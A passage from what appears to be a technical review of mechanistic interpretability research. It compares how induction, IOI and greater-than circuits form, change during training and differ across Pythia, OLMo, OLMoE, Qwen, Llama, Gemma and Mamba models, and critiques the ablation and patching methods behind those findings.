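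All the Pythia models trained on the same data with the same batch size, which could explain their similar timing. Results from other families are more mixed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, applied the 50× induction cut-off at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Pythia 1B had at least five induction heads by 6 billion tokens. OLMo 1B had one of its final three by 2 billion tokens and a second by 10 billion, but did not have three above the cut-off until 23 billion. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already had five.

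*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a much larger gap within one family. It tested OLMo-2 models on prompts in which labels either recurred or each appeared only once, to see whether the models held back from giving a label when none recurred. The 7B model gave a label on only 17% of the non-recurring prompts after 42 billion tokens. The 1B model took between 315 and 839 billion tokens to fall to that level. By another measure in the paper, the 1B model never learned the task, so its late change may not reflect the same ability. Even so, Tigges and colleagues could not test this kind of case, because they chose tasks that even small models can learn.

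When a head is judged to have formed also depends on the test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) examined heads that would become first-token heads in OLMo 1B. At 2 billion tokens they barely attended to the first token, but removing them already reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing matched controls. In Pythia at step 512, the attention pattern was present but the heads had no measurable function. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that models learn different examples of one copying task at different times, though mostly with the same heads. Averaging over 70 IOI prompts, as Tigges and colleagues did, can hide such differences.

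### Heads that lose their roles

Attention head types are more stable than the individual heads that perform them. In Pythia 160M, L4H6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. L5H9, the main successor head, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as L11H0 became better at it. The model's performance did not fall, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help maintain it, but leave the mechanism to later work.

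The label "name mover" is imprecise here because the copy score tests only what a head writes, so an induction head could also pass. But other studies have found the same kind of turnover with different tests. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied subject-verb agreement, and in every model it tested, the three leading heads at step 2,000 were not the same three as at step 143,000. In Pythia 1B, L15H7 and L15H2 were the most important early on, but L13H7 had overtaken them by step 18,000. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which tracks how a model recalls facts, also reports heads switching between inactive, specialised and general roles.

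Xu tested causally whether the heads responsible for induction change during training. In all three models, the heads above the cut-off when the circuit first formed and those above it at the end of training overlapped by only about a third (shared heads divided by all heads in either group). For Pythia 1B, this is consistent with five early heads, of which two remained and one new head joined them. In OLMo 1B, the overlap is low only because more heads joined later.

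Xu then removed heads from the finished models and measured the change in accuracy on the artificial A B … A sequences:

| Head | Model | Induction selectivity, early | At the end | Mostly attends at the end to | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H7 | Pythia 1B | 164× | About 50× | The first token | +0.3 points (removed with two similar heads) |
| L10H2 | OLMoE | 59× | 20× | The first token | −0.3 points |
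| L6H1 | OLMoE | 156× | 1× | Earlier copies of the current token | −3.1 points |
| L9H8 | OLMoE | 25× | 165× | The induction position | −4.3 points (removed with other late arrivals) |

Heads that became attention sinks no longer mattered for induction, although removing the three Pythia heads had caused a 10.2-point drop when the circuit first formed. L6H1 became a duplicate-token head and still mattered. Xu describes induction as including a step that finds an earlier copy of the current token. The standard circuit has no separate step for this, so a duplicate-token head feeding an induction head looks more like pointer arithmetic. If OLMoE uses pointer arithmetic, it may have changed part of its algorithm as well as its heads, but confirming this would require path patching.

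Xu concludes that the induction ability stays stable while its heads change. But the size of Pythia 1B's drop implies that it scored at least 10.2% early on, and it finished at 4.05%, so the ability declined on this test. Some heads that seem to have lost their function may have taken on another that tests with random tokens can't detect, like the induction heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that become function-vector heads.

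Some of the apparent turnover in heads could come from how circuits are found. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated searches on the same kind of input gave different circuits. Yet in every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task in one fully trained model.

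Tigges and colleagues report that circuits overlap more from checkpoint to checkpoint in larger models, which they interpret as greater stability. Without a baseline for repeated searches at one checkpoint, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models rather than from the search. This concern applies less to Xu's results, which come from testing each head directly.

### Whether the algorithm persists

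To test whether the algorithm survived these changes, Tigges and colleagues scored each step of the IOI circuit at successive checkpoints. For a group of heads $C$ and the components $R$ that it is supposed to influence, the score is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_{h \in C} |\Delta_h|}{\sum_{h} |\Delta_h|}$$

where $\Delta_h$ is the change in the model's preference for the right name when path patching alters what head $h$ sends to $R$, and the lower sum covers all heads that could affect $R$. At the copying step, $C$ contains the name movers and copy-suppression heads, and $R$ is the output. If L4H6 stops copying and another name mover takes over with the same effect, the score stays the same.

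In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy-suppression heads. No model's scores shifted sharply when heads changed roles.

This is good evidence that the same broad kinds of head still contribute most to solving the task as models grow, but the tests for each type were lenient. A head needed a copy score of only 10% to count as a name mover, and an average GPT-2 small head may score nearly 20%. At the repeat-detection step, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, plus a manual check of its behaviour. Many heads could pass, so a score of 50% might not be far above chance. Scoring random groups of heads of the same size would show how far above chance the results are.

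The scores also cannot show that two models use name movers in the same way. When Xu removed heads by type from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a different type mattered most for IOI in each model. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover one model family with a shared design and training setup, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

### Circuit size

Larger Pythia models had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and its average number of circuit components was 0.72 for IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for pronouns. Tigges and colleagues infer that larger models spread the same roles over more heads instead of giving each head a narrower role.

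These correlations come from at most six model sizes, and with six points a correlation below about 0.81 is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The number of heads in these six models also correlates with parameter count at about 0.9, so circuits that used a fixed share of heads would grow in much the same way.

Results also depend on the method used to find circuits. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied the same gradient method to models with up to 4 billion parameters. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. In two Gemma 2 models, more than 90% of the circuit components were MLPs. A growing component count therefore does not necessarily mean that more heads are doing the task.

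Venkatesh repeated the 80% removal count on IOI and found five heads in Pythia 160M, two in Pythia 1.4B, three in Pythia 6.9B, and one in each of three Qwen2.5 models. This does not directly contradict Tigges and colleagues, since a circuit can contain many heads and still fail when it loses one. The test also may not have measured the ability well, because the intact Pythia models preferred the right name by only 0.29 to 0.55 logits, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original IOI study.

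The critical Qwen2.5 head also changed position with size, from the last layer of the 0.5B model to the first layer of the 1.5B and 7B models. In the two larger models, removing a single set of first-layer keys and values also destroyed most factual recall, so the head is probably important for many tasks rather than specialised for IOI.

If circuits carry over between model sizes, a small model's circuit should help predict a larger one's. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a map from component importance in a 1B Llama model to component importance in a 3B one, using five tasks, and tested it on a sixth. Their score is higher for circuits that recover the model's behaviour with few components, and a random map scores 0.25.

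For addition, the map scored 0.51, compared with 0.34 with the small model's scores scrambled, so the small model's circuit helped. For IOI, the map scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 with scrambled scores and 0.28 when the circuit was found directly in the 3B model. Transfer was weaker across larger size gaps and in Qwen2.5. The Llama pair was a favourable case because both models descend from Llama-3.1-8B.

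## Whether different model families use the same head types for the same task

The Pythia models differ mostly in size but share their training data, tokenizer and training recipe. Any of these could explain why Tigges and colleagues found the same kinds of head solving the IOI task across the family. A harder test needs models from developers who made different choices. Xu ran four tasks on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE and concluded that the three models solve the same task with different head types. The measurements clearly show only that removing heads of one type harms performance much more in some models than in others.

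### Four tasks in three models

OLMo 1B and OLMoE both learned from DCLM and have similar designs, except that each OLMoE layer has 64 alternative MLPs and a router that picks eight of them for each token. Pythia 1B learned from the Pile. Xu gave all three models the same prompts, made only of words that are a single token in each model's vocabulary. Besides IOI and greater-than (the war-dates task), the tasks were:

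- Successor sequences: the model sees five items of a series, such as days, months or numbers, and has to give the sixth.
- Variable binding: given "John lives in Paris. Mary lives in London. John lives in", the model should answer "Paris".

Xu screened the heads for each task by choosing attention patterns that a solution might need, ranking all heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, and taking the top few, usually five. Xu then ablated the chosen heads together, replacing their outputs with averages, and compared the change in accuracy with the change from ablating ten randomly drawn sets of matched control heads.

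Four screens cover IOI. Two are the previous-token and induction screens, with the selectivity cut-offs of 100× and 50×. The other two look at the final word, "to". If $a_M$ is a head's attention to "Mary" and $a_{J_1}$ and $a_{J_2}$ are its attention to the two mentions of "John", the scores are

$$\text{name-mover} = \frac{a_M}{\max(a_{J_1}, a_{J_2})}, \qquad \text{S-inhibition} = \frac{\max(a_{J_1}, a_{J_2})}{a_M}$$

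An S-inhibition candidate must score at least 2 and put at least 0.1 of its attention on one occurrence of "John". These screens test only where a head attends, so a copy-suppression head that attends to "John" would also count as an S-inhibition candidate.

### Three different results on IOI

All three models rank "Mary" above "John" on at least 99.6% of prompts. Accuracy is lower because "Mary" must also rank above every other token. In OLMoE, a word that is not a name ranks first on about 41% of prompts. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the mean and standard deviation of the ten random draws in brackets where Xu gives them.

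| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

The most damaging removal is a different one in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia, S-inhibition candidates in OLMo and name-mover candidates in OLMoE.

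The result for Pythia is the most surprising. In GPT-2 small, previous-token heads help with IOI by feeding induction heads, but removing Pythia's induction heads lowers its IOI score by only one point. Either Pythia's previous-token heads help in some other way, or they feed weaker induction heads that fall below the cut-off. Path patching could distinguish these explanations. General damage probably doesn't explain the 82-point drop from removing the eight previous-token heads, since removing the same heads leaves Pythia's accuracy on greater-than unchanged. But the ten-draw controls leave out the previous-token screen, so it is unclear how much of that drop would occur if any eight heads in those layers were removed.

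Xu divides each effect by its control, which makes the OLMoE name-mover result look the most specific, at 34 times the random effect, mainly because the random effect happens to be close to zero. Measured in standard deviations of the random draws, the gap between effect and control is 3.4 for OLMoE's name movers, 3.9 for Pythia's S-inhibition candidates and 2.7 for OLMo's. All three gaps are fairly convincing, and none is much larger than the others.

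It is also unclear whether OLMo's heads do S-inhibition. Xu describes them as reading the repeated name and writing a signal that lowers its logit. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads instead change where the name movers attend. Directly lowering the logit is closer to the behavior of the heads Dahiya and Blondin found in Pythia, so OLMo and Pythia may share a mechanism under different names.

### Five outcomes of a screen

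Heads that attend in the expected way can turn out to matter a lot, a little or not at all. Xu sorts the results into five outcomes:

1. *Primary cause*: removing the heads does more damage than removing any other group, and at least three times as much as removing random heads. On greater-than, five heads in Pythia cost 69 points and random heads cost none.
2. *Secondary cause*: removing the heads does clear damage, typically ten points or more, but another group matters more. The S-inhibition candidates in Pythia are an example.
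3. *Correlate*: the heads attend as expected, but the answer is already in the residual stream by the time they act. Xu puts Pythia's name-mover candidates here.
4. *Interferer*: removing the heads improves the model. On variable binding, Pythia's accuracy rises from 49% to 86% without the five heads that attend most to the right city.
5. *Null*: removing the heads does no more than removing random ones. In OLMoE, the five successor candidates cost 2 points, while random heads cost 21 on average.

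The correlate label doesn't fit Pythia's name movers well. Removing them alone raises accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with the S-inhibition candidates lowers it by 53, against 33 for the S-inhibition candidates alone. The average margin between the two names also flips, from 4.00 logits in favour of "Mary" to 0.47 in favour of "John". So the name-mover candidates contribute something when the other group is missing, which suggests that the two groups compensate for each other. Xu also reads this as a redundant second pathway, which is hard to reconcile with calling the name movers correlates.

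Only one clear case supports the interferer category. The five heads attend almost as much to the wrong city as to the right one, and four of them are attention sinks by Xu's classification. When Xu excluded sinks and removed the next five candidates instead, Pythia's score fell by 16 points. In OLMo, the same filter excluded heads that the model relied on. All five of OLMo's top candidates are sinks by this classification, yet removing three of them individually lowered the score by 6, 10 and 17 points, while removing the filtered replacements lowered it by less than one.

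Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time, arguing that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects. This does not hold for the five Pythia heads. Removing each one alone adds 13 to 23 points, for a total of at least 65, but removing all five together adds 37. One-at-a-time removal also understates the importance of heads that back each other up, such as the secret-code heads in Xu's 51-million-parameter model.

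### When the margin changes but the answer does not

Removing the S-inhibition candidates from OLMoE barely affects its accuracy, but the average margin of "Mary" over "John" falls from 3.95 logits to 0.95. A margin of 3.95 makes "Mary" about 52 times as probable as "John", while a margin of 0.95 makes it about 2.6 times as probable. Similarly, removing the five task-specific heads from OLMo on the greater-than task cuts the margin from 5.0 logits to 3.0 but lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points, because the right answers still score higher than the wrong ones.

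These cases weaken the claim that the three models rely on different head types. The S-inhibition candidates look important for accuracy in Pythia and OLMo but not in OLMoE. They do affect the margin in OLMoE, so heads with this attention pattern seem to contribute to IOI in all three models. The ten-draw controls cover only accuracy, so the size of the margin effect relative to random heads is less certain.

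The choice of measure can change which group of heads ranks first. On the greater-than task, removing OLMoE's previous-token heads lowers accuracy more than removing its task-specific heads (6.0 points against 4.6), but lowers the margin slightly less (2.21 logits against 2.33).

### How different the twelve results are

Xu's main claim is that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same primary screen at a comparable effect size. The table gives the most damaging screen for each combination and the change in accuracy. "Task-specific" means the heads that attend most to the position the task seems to need.

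| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | Name-mover, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific, −69 | Task-specific, −1 (margin −2.0 logits) | Previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | Task-specific, −38 | Task-specific, −81 | Previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | Task-specific without sinks, −16 | Previous-token, −32 | Previous-token, −38 |

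The claim does not quite hold even as stated, because OLMo and OLMoE have the same primary screen on variable binding, with effects of 32 and 38 points. The claim is also a lenient test, because effect sizes measured in different models on tasks of different difficulty will almost never match. If effect size is left out, previous-token heads come first in five of the 12 cases, and IOI is the only task on which all three models differ.

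Heads that pass the same screen can still be of different types. The five greater-than heads in Pythia all attend from the end of the prompt to the last two digits of the first year. But they include an induction head (L7H0), a strong attention sink that also attends to the previous and current tokens (L4H1), two weak sinks and one head that fits no standard type. Pythia's strongest induction head, L4H4, is not among them.

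The successor row provides little evidence. All five of OLMo's candidates are in the first layer, where removing five random heads causes an average drop of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. The candidates' 81-point drop is therefore only 1.3 standard deviations above that average. In Pythia, removing random heads causes an average drop of 21.0 points with a standard deviation of 29.5, so the candidates' 38-point drop is well within the normal range. Pythia's top successor candidate, L3H5, is also its strongest previous-token head, so the task-specific and previous-token screens partly measure the same head. Xu acknowledges that first-layer screens have weak controls and recommends relying on the previous-token results instead, but those are the ones without ten-draw controls.

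### What a screen can miss

A head type could look unimportant because the screen picked the wrong heads or too few of them. The induction screen removes three heads from Pythia 1B, but Xu's own sweep found that Pythia's circuit includes about six. The name-mover and S-inhibition screens take five heads in every model. In OLMo, the fifth name-mover candidate attends to "Mary" only 2.25 times as much as to "John", compared with 20 times for Pythia's first candidate.

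That ratio can also mislead. The name-mover score has no minimum attention, so a head that put 0.02 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.001 on "John" would score 20 while moving almost no information. Pythia's top candidate, L13H1, is one of the four heads that Xu classes as sinks in the variable-binding test. A copy score like the one Wang and colleagues used would be an easy way to check whether L13H1 moves names at all.

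Models may also differ in how well they recover from losing heads. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* grouped heads that tend to focus on the same inputs and removed one group from each model on ordinary text:

| Model | Heads removed | Fall in the correct token's logit | Rise in loss | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 9 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 27.9% → 21.1% |
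| OLMo 1B | 10 | 4.88 | 1.44 | 27.8% → 10.4% |

The paper's explanation is that Pythia's later layers rebuild more of what the removed heads supplied. If so, removing equally important heads would do less visible damage in Pythia than in OLMo, and comparing the two models' ablation results would be misleading. But probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so if the removal also lowered the logits of most other tokens, the loss would hardly change even without any rebuilding.

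The screens could be calibrated on OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts in Wang and colleagues' IOI test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%. Xu mistakenly rules out GPT-2 small as a check, writing that it cannot solve IOI and citing an accuracy of 13% and a preference for the right name on 57% of prompts. Those figures come from "GPT-2 124M", the reproduction trained on FineWeb.

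GPT-2 small would therefore be the best model to try the four screens on, because path patching has already shown which heads do what. If the S-inhibition screen missed the known S-inhibition heads there, its results in OLMo and OLMoE would mean much less. Pythia 160M could serve as a second check, since *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists three S-inhibition heads, four name movers and a negative name mover for it.

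Training also has a large effect on how well a model does indirect object identification (IOI). Of two models with the same number of layers and heads but different training data, one performed near chance and the other was nearly perfect.

### Do mixture-of-experts models lean on previous-token heads?

The previous-token screen is the most damaging one for OLMoE on three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that this is typical of mixture-of-experts models of about this size, because they send each token through only a few experts and so need a stable way to pass information between positions, which previous-token heads provide. IOI would be an exception because the task consists of attending to a name and copying it. Xu predicts the same pattern in other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX, and in one trained on the Pile, but not in dense models trained on DCLM.

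The evidence for this is thin. On greater-than, the previous-token heads lead by 1.4 points when measured by accuracy but trail when measured by margin. On variable binding, the dense OLMo shows the same pattern. The remaining evidence is the successor task, where removing the previous-token heads lowers accuracy by 58 points. But one of those eight heads, L0H1, is in the first layer, where removing any type of head can hurt performance. On IOI, removing the same eight heads raised accuracy by 26 points, perhaps because it made words other than names less likely. With only one mixture-of-experts model and one training run, any of these results could be specific to OLMoE.

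*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* found another difference between OLMoE and the two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. Removing a group of 22 heads that tended to focus together *improved* OLMoE's loss on ordinary text by more than removing random heads did, while removing groups found in a similar way harmed the dense models. This is a reason to be careful with methods developed on dense models, but it isn't evidence about previous-token heads in particular.

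### Numerical comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared larger models on a different version of the greater-than task in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. The prompt is "Is 1987 > 1923? Answer:", and the model should prefer "Yes" to "No". All six models got at least 98% right. For each head, they copied its output at the last position from a "Yes" prompt into a run on the same prompt with the numbers swapped, and measured how far the answer moved from "No" to "Yes". A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means the answer moved all the way to "Yes".

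| Model | Strongest head | Score | Second head's score | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | L17H1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L24H5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | L22H5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | L18H15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | L15H4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | L25H8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.62 |

In the four Qwen models, one or two heads in a single layer seem to write the answer. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along its two directions of greatest variation, "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before that layer and separated after it. In Llama and Gemma, the prompts separated before the layer with the strongest head, as early as layer 13 in Llama and partly by layer 18 in Gemma. The strongest head in these two models therefore probably amplifies an answer that earlier components computed.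 Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the circuit is consistent within the Qwen family but does not carry over to other families.

The Qwen models are consistent in one respect that the paper does not mention, the relative depth of their strongest heads. These heads sit at relative depths of 0.64 to 0.69, although their layer numbers range from 17 to 24. This supports the fixed-fraction claim better than most of the evidence in the Pythia and OLMo head lists.

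But the contrast with the other families is less sharp than the conclusion suggests. Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a bigger gap than in any of the Qwen models, and only Gemma's scores are spread out. Overlap along two directions also does not show that the answer is absent, since a difference could lie in a direction with less variation. A trained probe would be a better test. The path-patching results vary within Qwen too. The strongest connection between heads scores 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B.

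Llama and Gemma are the two largest models and the only two labelled as instruction-tuned, so size or chat training, rather than family, could explain the contrast. Bhardia and colleagues also did not report what the strongest heads attend to, so their results show where the answer appears in each model but not whether the heads are of the same type.

Other comparisons disagree about which families concentrate a task in a few heads:

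- Venkatesh credited grouped-query attention for the Qwen2.5 models' reliance on a single head in IOI. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 use it as well, so it cannot by itself explain why Gemma looks diffuse on numerical comparison.
- *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked at how a hint in the prompt gets a model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models all relied on a small set of middle and late heads, and this time a Qwen model, the 14B one, was the most spread out. The search covered only a band of roughly 40% of each model's layers, chosen in advance, so the agreement on depth is partly built in.
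- *Beyond Patching* (2026) traced greater-than to two attention heads in GPT-2 small but to five heads and an MLP component in Pythia 160M. These models both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so size can't be the reason.

The five Pythia 160M heads in the last comparison include L5H0, one of the model's induction heads, and L5H9, its main successor head for most of training. A successor head could plausibly contribute to a task about larger numbers.

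### How both findings can be true

Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy-suppression heads account for over 70% of the effect at the last step of IOI in Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Xu found that removing name-mover candidates from Pythia 1B does no harm. Both studied Pythia, so differences between families cannot explain the disagreement, and at least some of it must come from the methods.

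Path patching holds the other heads fixed, whereas ablation lets later heads compensate, so the two methods measure different things. For example, two models might both use S-inhibition heads and name movers, with spare name movers in the first and spare S-inhibition heads in the second. Removing name movers would hurt only the second model, and removing S-inhibition heads would hurt only the first. Xu's protocol would then give a different primary cause for each model, while Tigges and colleagues' scores would show the same algorithm in both. Pythia's large loss when both groups are removed is consistent with this explanation.

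This could reconcile the IOI results, but some differences between families are probably real. OLMoE does better on IOI without previous-token heads, so it seems to use them differently from a model with no spare ones, whichever measure is used.

The easiest way to separate the effect of the method from that of the model family is to swap the methods between families, which requires no training. Applying Xu's four screens to Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters would show whether the primary cause changes within a family. Scoring OLMo 1B and OLMoE step by step, using the method of Tigges and colleagues, would show whether the algorithm changes between families. Testing the nine seeds of Pythia 160M and 410M that Trott used would show how much the primary cause varies by chance. Bali and colleagues argue that a circuit from a single trained model should not be treated as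 definitive until it recurs in retrained copies, and Xu acknowledges not knowing whether the primary causes would survive retraining.

Separating the effects of data and architecture would require training 12 new models with about a billion active parameters each: dense and mixture-of-experts versions on both the Pile and DCLM, with one tokenizer and three seeds per combination. If the primary cause depended on the architecture regardless of the data, that would support Xu's hypothesis about mixture-of-experts models. If it varied as much between seeds as between architectures, the differences in Xu's grid would be weak evidence about model families.

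## Copying in models without standard attention

Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE differ in data and design, but all of them move information between tokens with the same kind of attention head. Some newer language models have few of these heads or none, because a transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all of them, which takes a lot of memory and compute on long texts. The newer models can still continue A B … A with B, so they can be used to test whether induction depends on attention heads.

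### A memory of fixed size

Mamba is a state-space model. Each layer carries a block of numbers called the state, which is as large after ten tokens as after a million. At every token, the layer updates the state and reads an output from it:

$$h_t = P_t h_{t-1} + R_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. Earlier state-space models used the same $P$, $R$ and $C$ at every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made them depend on the current token through a learned step size. When the step is close to zero, $P_t$ leaves the state almost unchanged and $R_t$ adds almost nothing to it. A large step overwrites much of the state.

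Before this update, Mamba uses a *short convolution* with fixed weights to blend each token's input with the inputs of the three tokens before it.

Linear attention arrives at a fixed-size state by a different route. If a head skips the softmax, its output is a plain sum of values weighted by match scores, and the sum can be rearranged:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i k_i^\top$$

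The layer then needs to keep only the matrix $S_i$, and Gu and Dao treat linear attention as a simple special case of a state-space model. The cost is interference. If $S$ holds two pairs whose keys have length one, reading it with $k_1$ gives $v_1 + (k_1 \cdot k_2)\,v_2$, so any overlap between the keys mixes the second value into the answer. A variant called DeltaNet reduces this problem. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, write its update as

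$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

With $\beta_t$ close to 1, the layer erases whatever it had stored under a key before it writes the new value.

### What induction means without heads

Researchers can still define something like a head in these models. When Mamba's recurrence is unrolled, the output at token $t$ is a weighted sum over earlier inputs. The weight on token $s$, $C_t P_t \cdots P_{s+1} R_s$, plays the role of attention from $t$ to $s$. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) use this view to compare Mamba models with transformers head by head.

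"Induction" could mean only that a model continues A B … A with B, by any mechanism. It could also mean a particular algorithm, in which the model attaches information about A to B before the second A appears, then uses the second A to look up B. In the narrowest sense, it means the previous-token head and induction head that carry out this algorithm in a transformer.

Gu and Dao tested only the behaviour. They trained a two-layer Mamba with 74,000 parameters on sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 16, and it scored 100% at every test length from 64 to 1,048,576 tokens. Attention models with 137,000 parameters also reached 100% at 256 tokens, but scored 5.5–7.8% at 16,384, which is about chance. The paper's figure of 99.8% is for selective copying, a different task in which the model must pick 16 scattered tokens out of noise.

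This task tests how well a model handles long inputs more than how much it can remember. A vocabulary of 16 allows at most 16 different keys, and a model that has learned to ignore filler can hold a few associations indefinitely. The attention models may have failed mostly because of how they encode position. At 512 tokens, a variant designed for longer texts scored 99.6%, while the other two scored 58.6% and 83.6%.

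### The induction circuit in Mamba-130M

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the mechanism in Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers and shares its tokenizer and training data with Pythia 160M. They used path patching on random sequences with 8 to 128 tokens between the two As, working backwards from the answer.

Anything a layer remembers about distant text has to pass through its state. They therefore replaced the state just before the second A with the state from a run in which another token stood in for B. Doing this in layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. In layer 20 the drop was only 0.7 to 2.0, and they describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant. In their results, though, layer 12 mattered more than layer 20 at distances of 64 and 128 tokens, with drops of about 2.

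Next they tested when B enters layer 17's state. Patching the state's input at B changed almost nothing, but patching it one token later lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. That later input comes from the short convolution, which also covers A and B. Corrupting the convolution's input at B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2, and corrupting its input at A lowered the logit by 8.3 to 11.4. So the convolution merges A and B, and the layer writes the result into its state one position late.

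| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Joining A to B | Previous-token head in an earlier layer | Short convolution in layer 17 |
| Where the result sits | At B | In the state, from the token after B |
| Looking up B at the second A | Induction head in a later layer | Layer 17 reads its own state |
| Layers needed | Two | One |

Mamba can do this in one layer because the convolution comes before the state update, so what the layer stores already depends on two neighbouring tokens. Olsson and colleagues gave one-layer transformers the same advantage by using blended keys.

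Wang, Ge and colleagues do not know why the layer writes the pair into its state one position after B. The convolution at B already covers A, so the layer could write the pair there. They saw the same delay in a first look at the IOI task, where information about each name entered the state at the token after the name.

Their evidence is stronger for writing to the state than for reading from it. None of the three patching experiments tests how the model retrieves B from the state at the second A, so the third row of the table rests partly on analogy with transformers. They also acknowledge that they have not measured how similar the two circuits are.

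*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied the same model with other tools and found a bottleneck in layer 20, where diverse information passes through a narrow subset of the parameters. Amplifying selected activations raised the model's score on a needle-in-a-haystack test from 84% to 92%. Layer 20 also had the second-largest effect in the patching results at distances up to 32 tokens, so the bottleneck could be connected to induction. But the method selects 668 of 768 subspaces, which is too many to show whether the improvement involves the induction circuit.

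### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared the two models without looking for any particular circuit. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer. Then they ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most strongly with its own.

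The average best correlation was 0.74. For comparison, the same search gave 0.76 in a Pythia model with a different seed and 0.81 in the original Pythia model with retrained autoencoders. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match therefore comes from the autoencoders. Changing the seed lowers the correlation by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02 more. Repeating the search with RWKV, another recurrent design, gave slightly lower correlations.

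The architecture gap is probably a little larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match, and a maximum over more candidates tends to be higher. The average is also a poor measure of how well complex features match. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, and two models with the same tokenizer would both be expected to represent those. Matches for more complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

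Matched features sit at similar relative depths. The best match for a feature in layer $l$ of Pythia (12 layers) is usually around layer $2l$ of Mamba (24 layers). A Mamba layer has no separate MLP and does roughly half the work of a transformer layer, so this is expected if both models go through similar stages. Searching from Mamba to Pythia gave a less even correspondence, with the first seven Mamba layers matching the first three Pythia layers.

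The induction circuit fits this pattern reasonably well. Pythia 160M needs two heads for induction, L5H0 and L8H2. L8H2 is at a relative depth of 0.75, the same as Mamba's layer 17, which is the eighteenth of 24. L5H0 is at 0.50, and the nearest Mamba layer with a noticeable effect is layer 12, at 0.54. With only two heads to compare, the match could easily be a coincidence.

### Which designs store associations in advance

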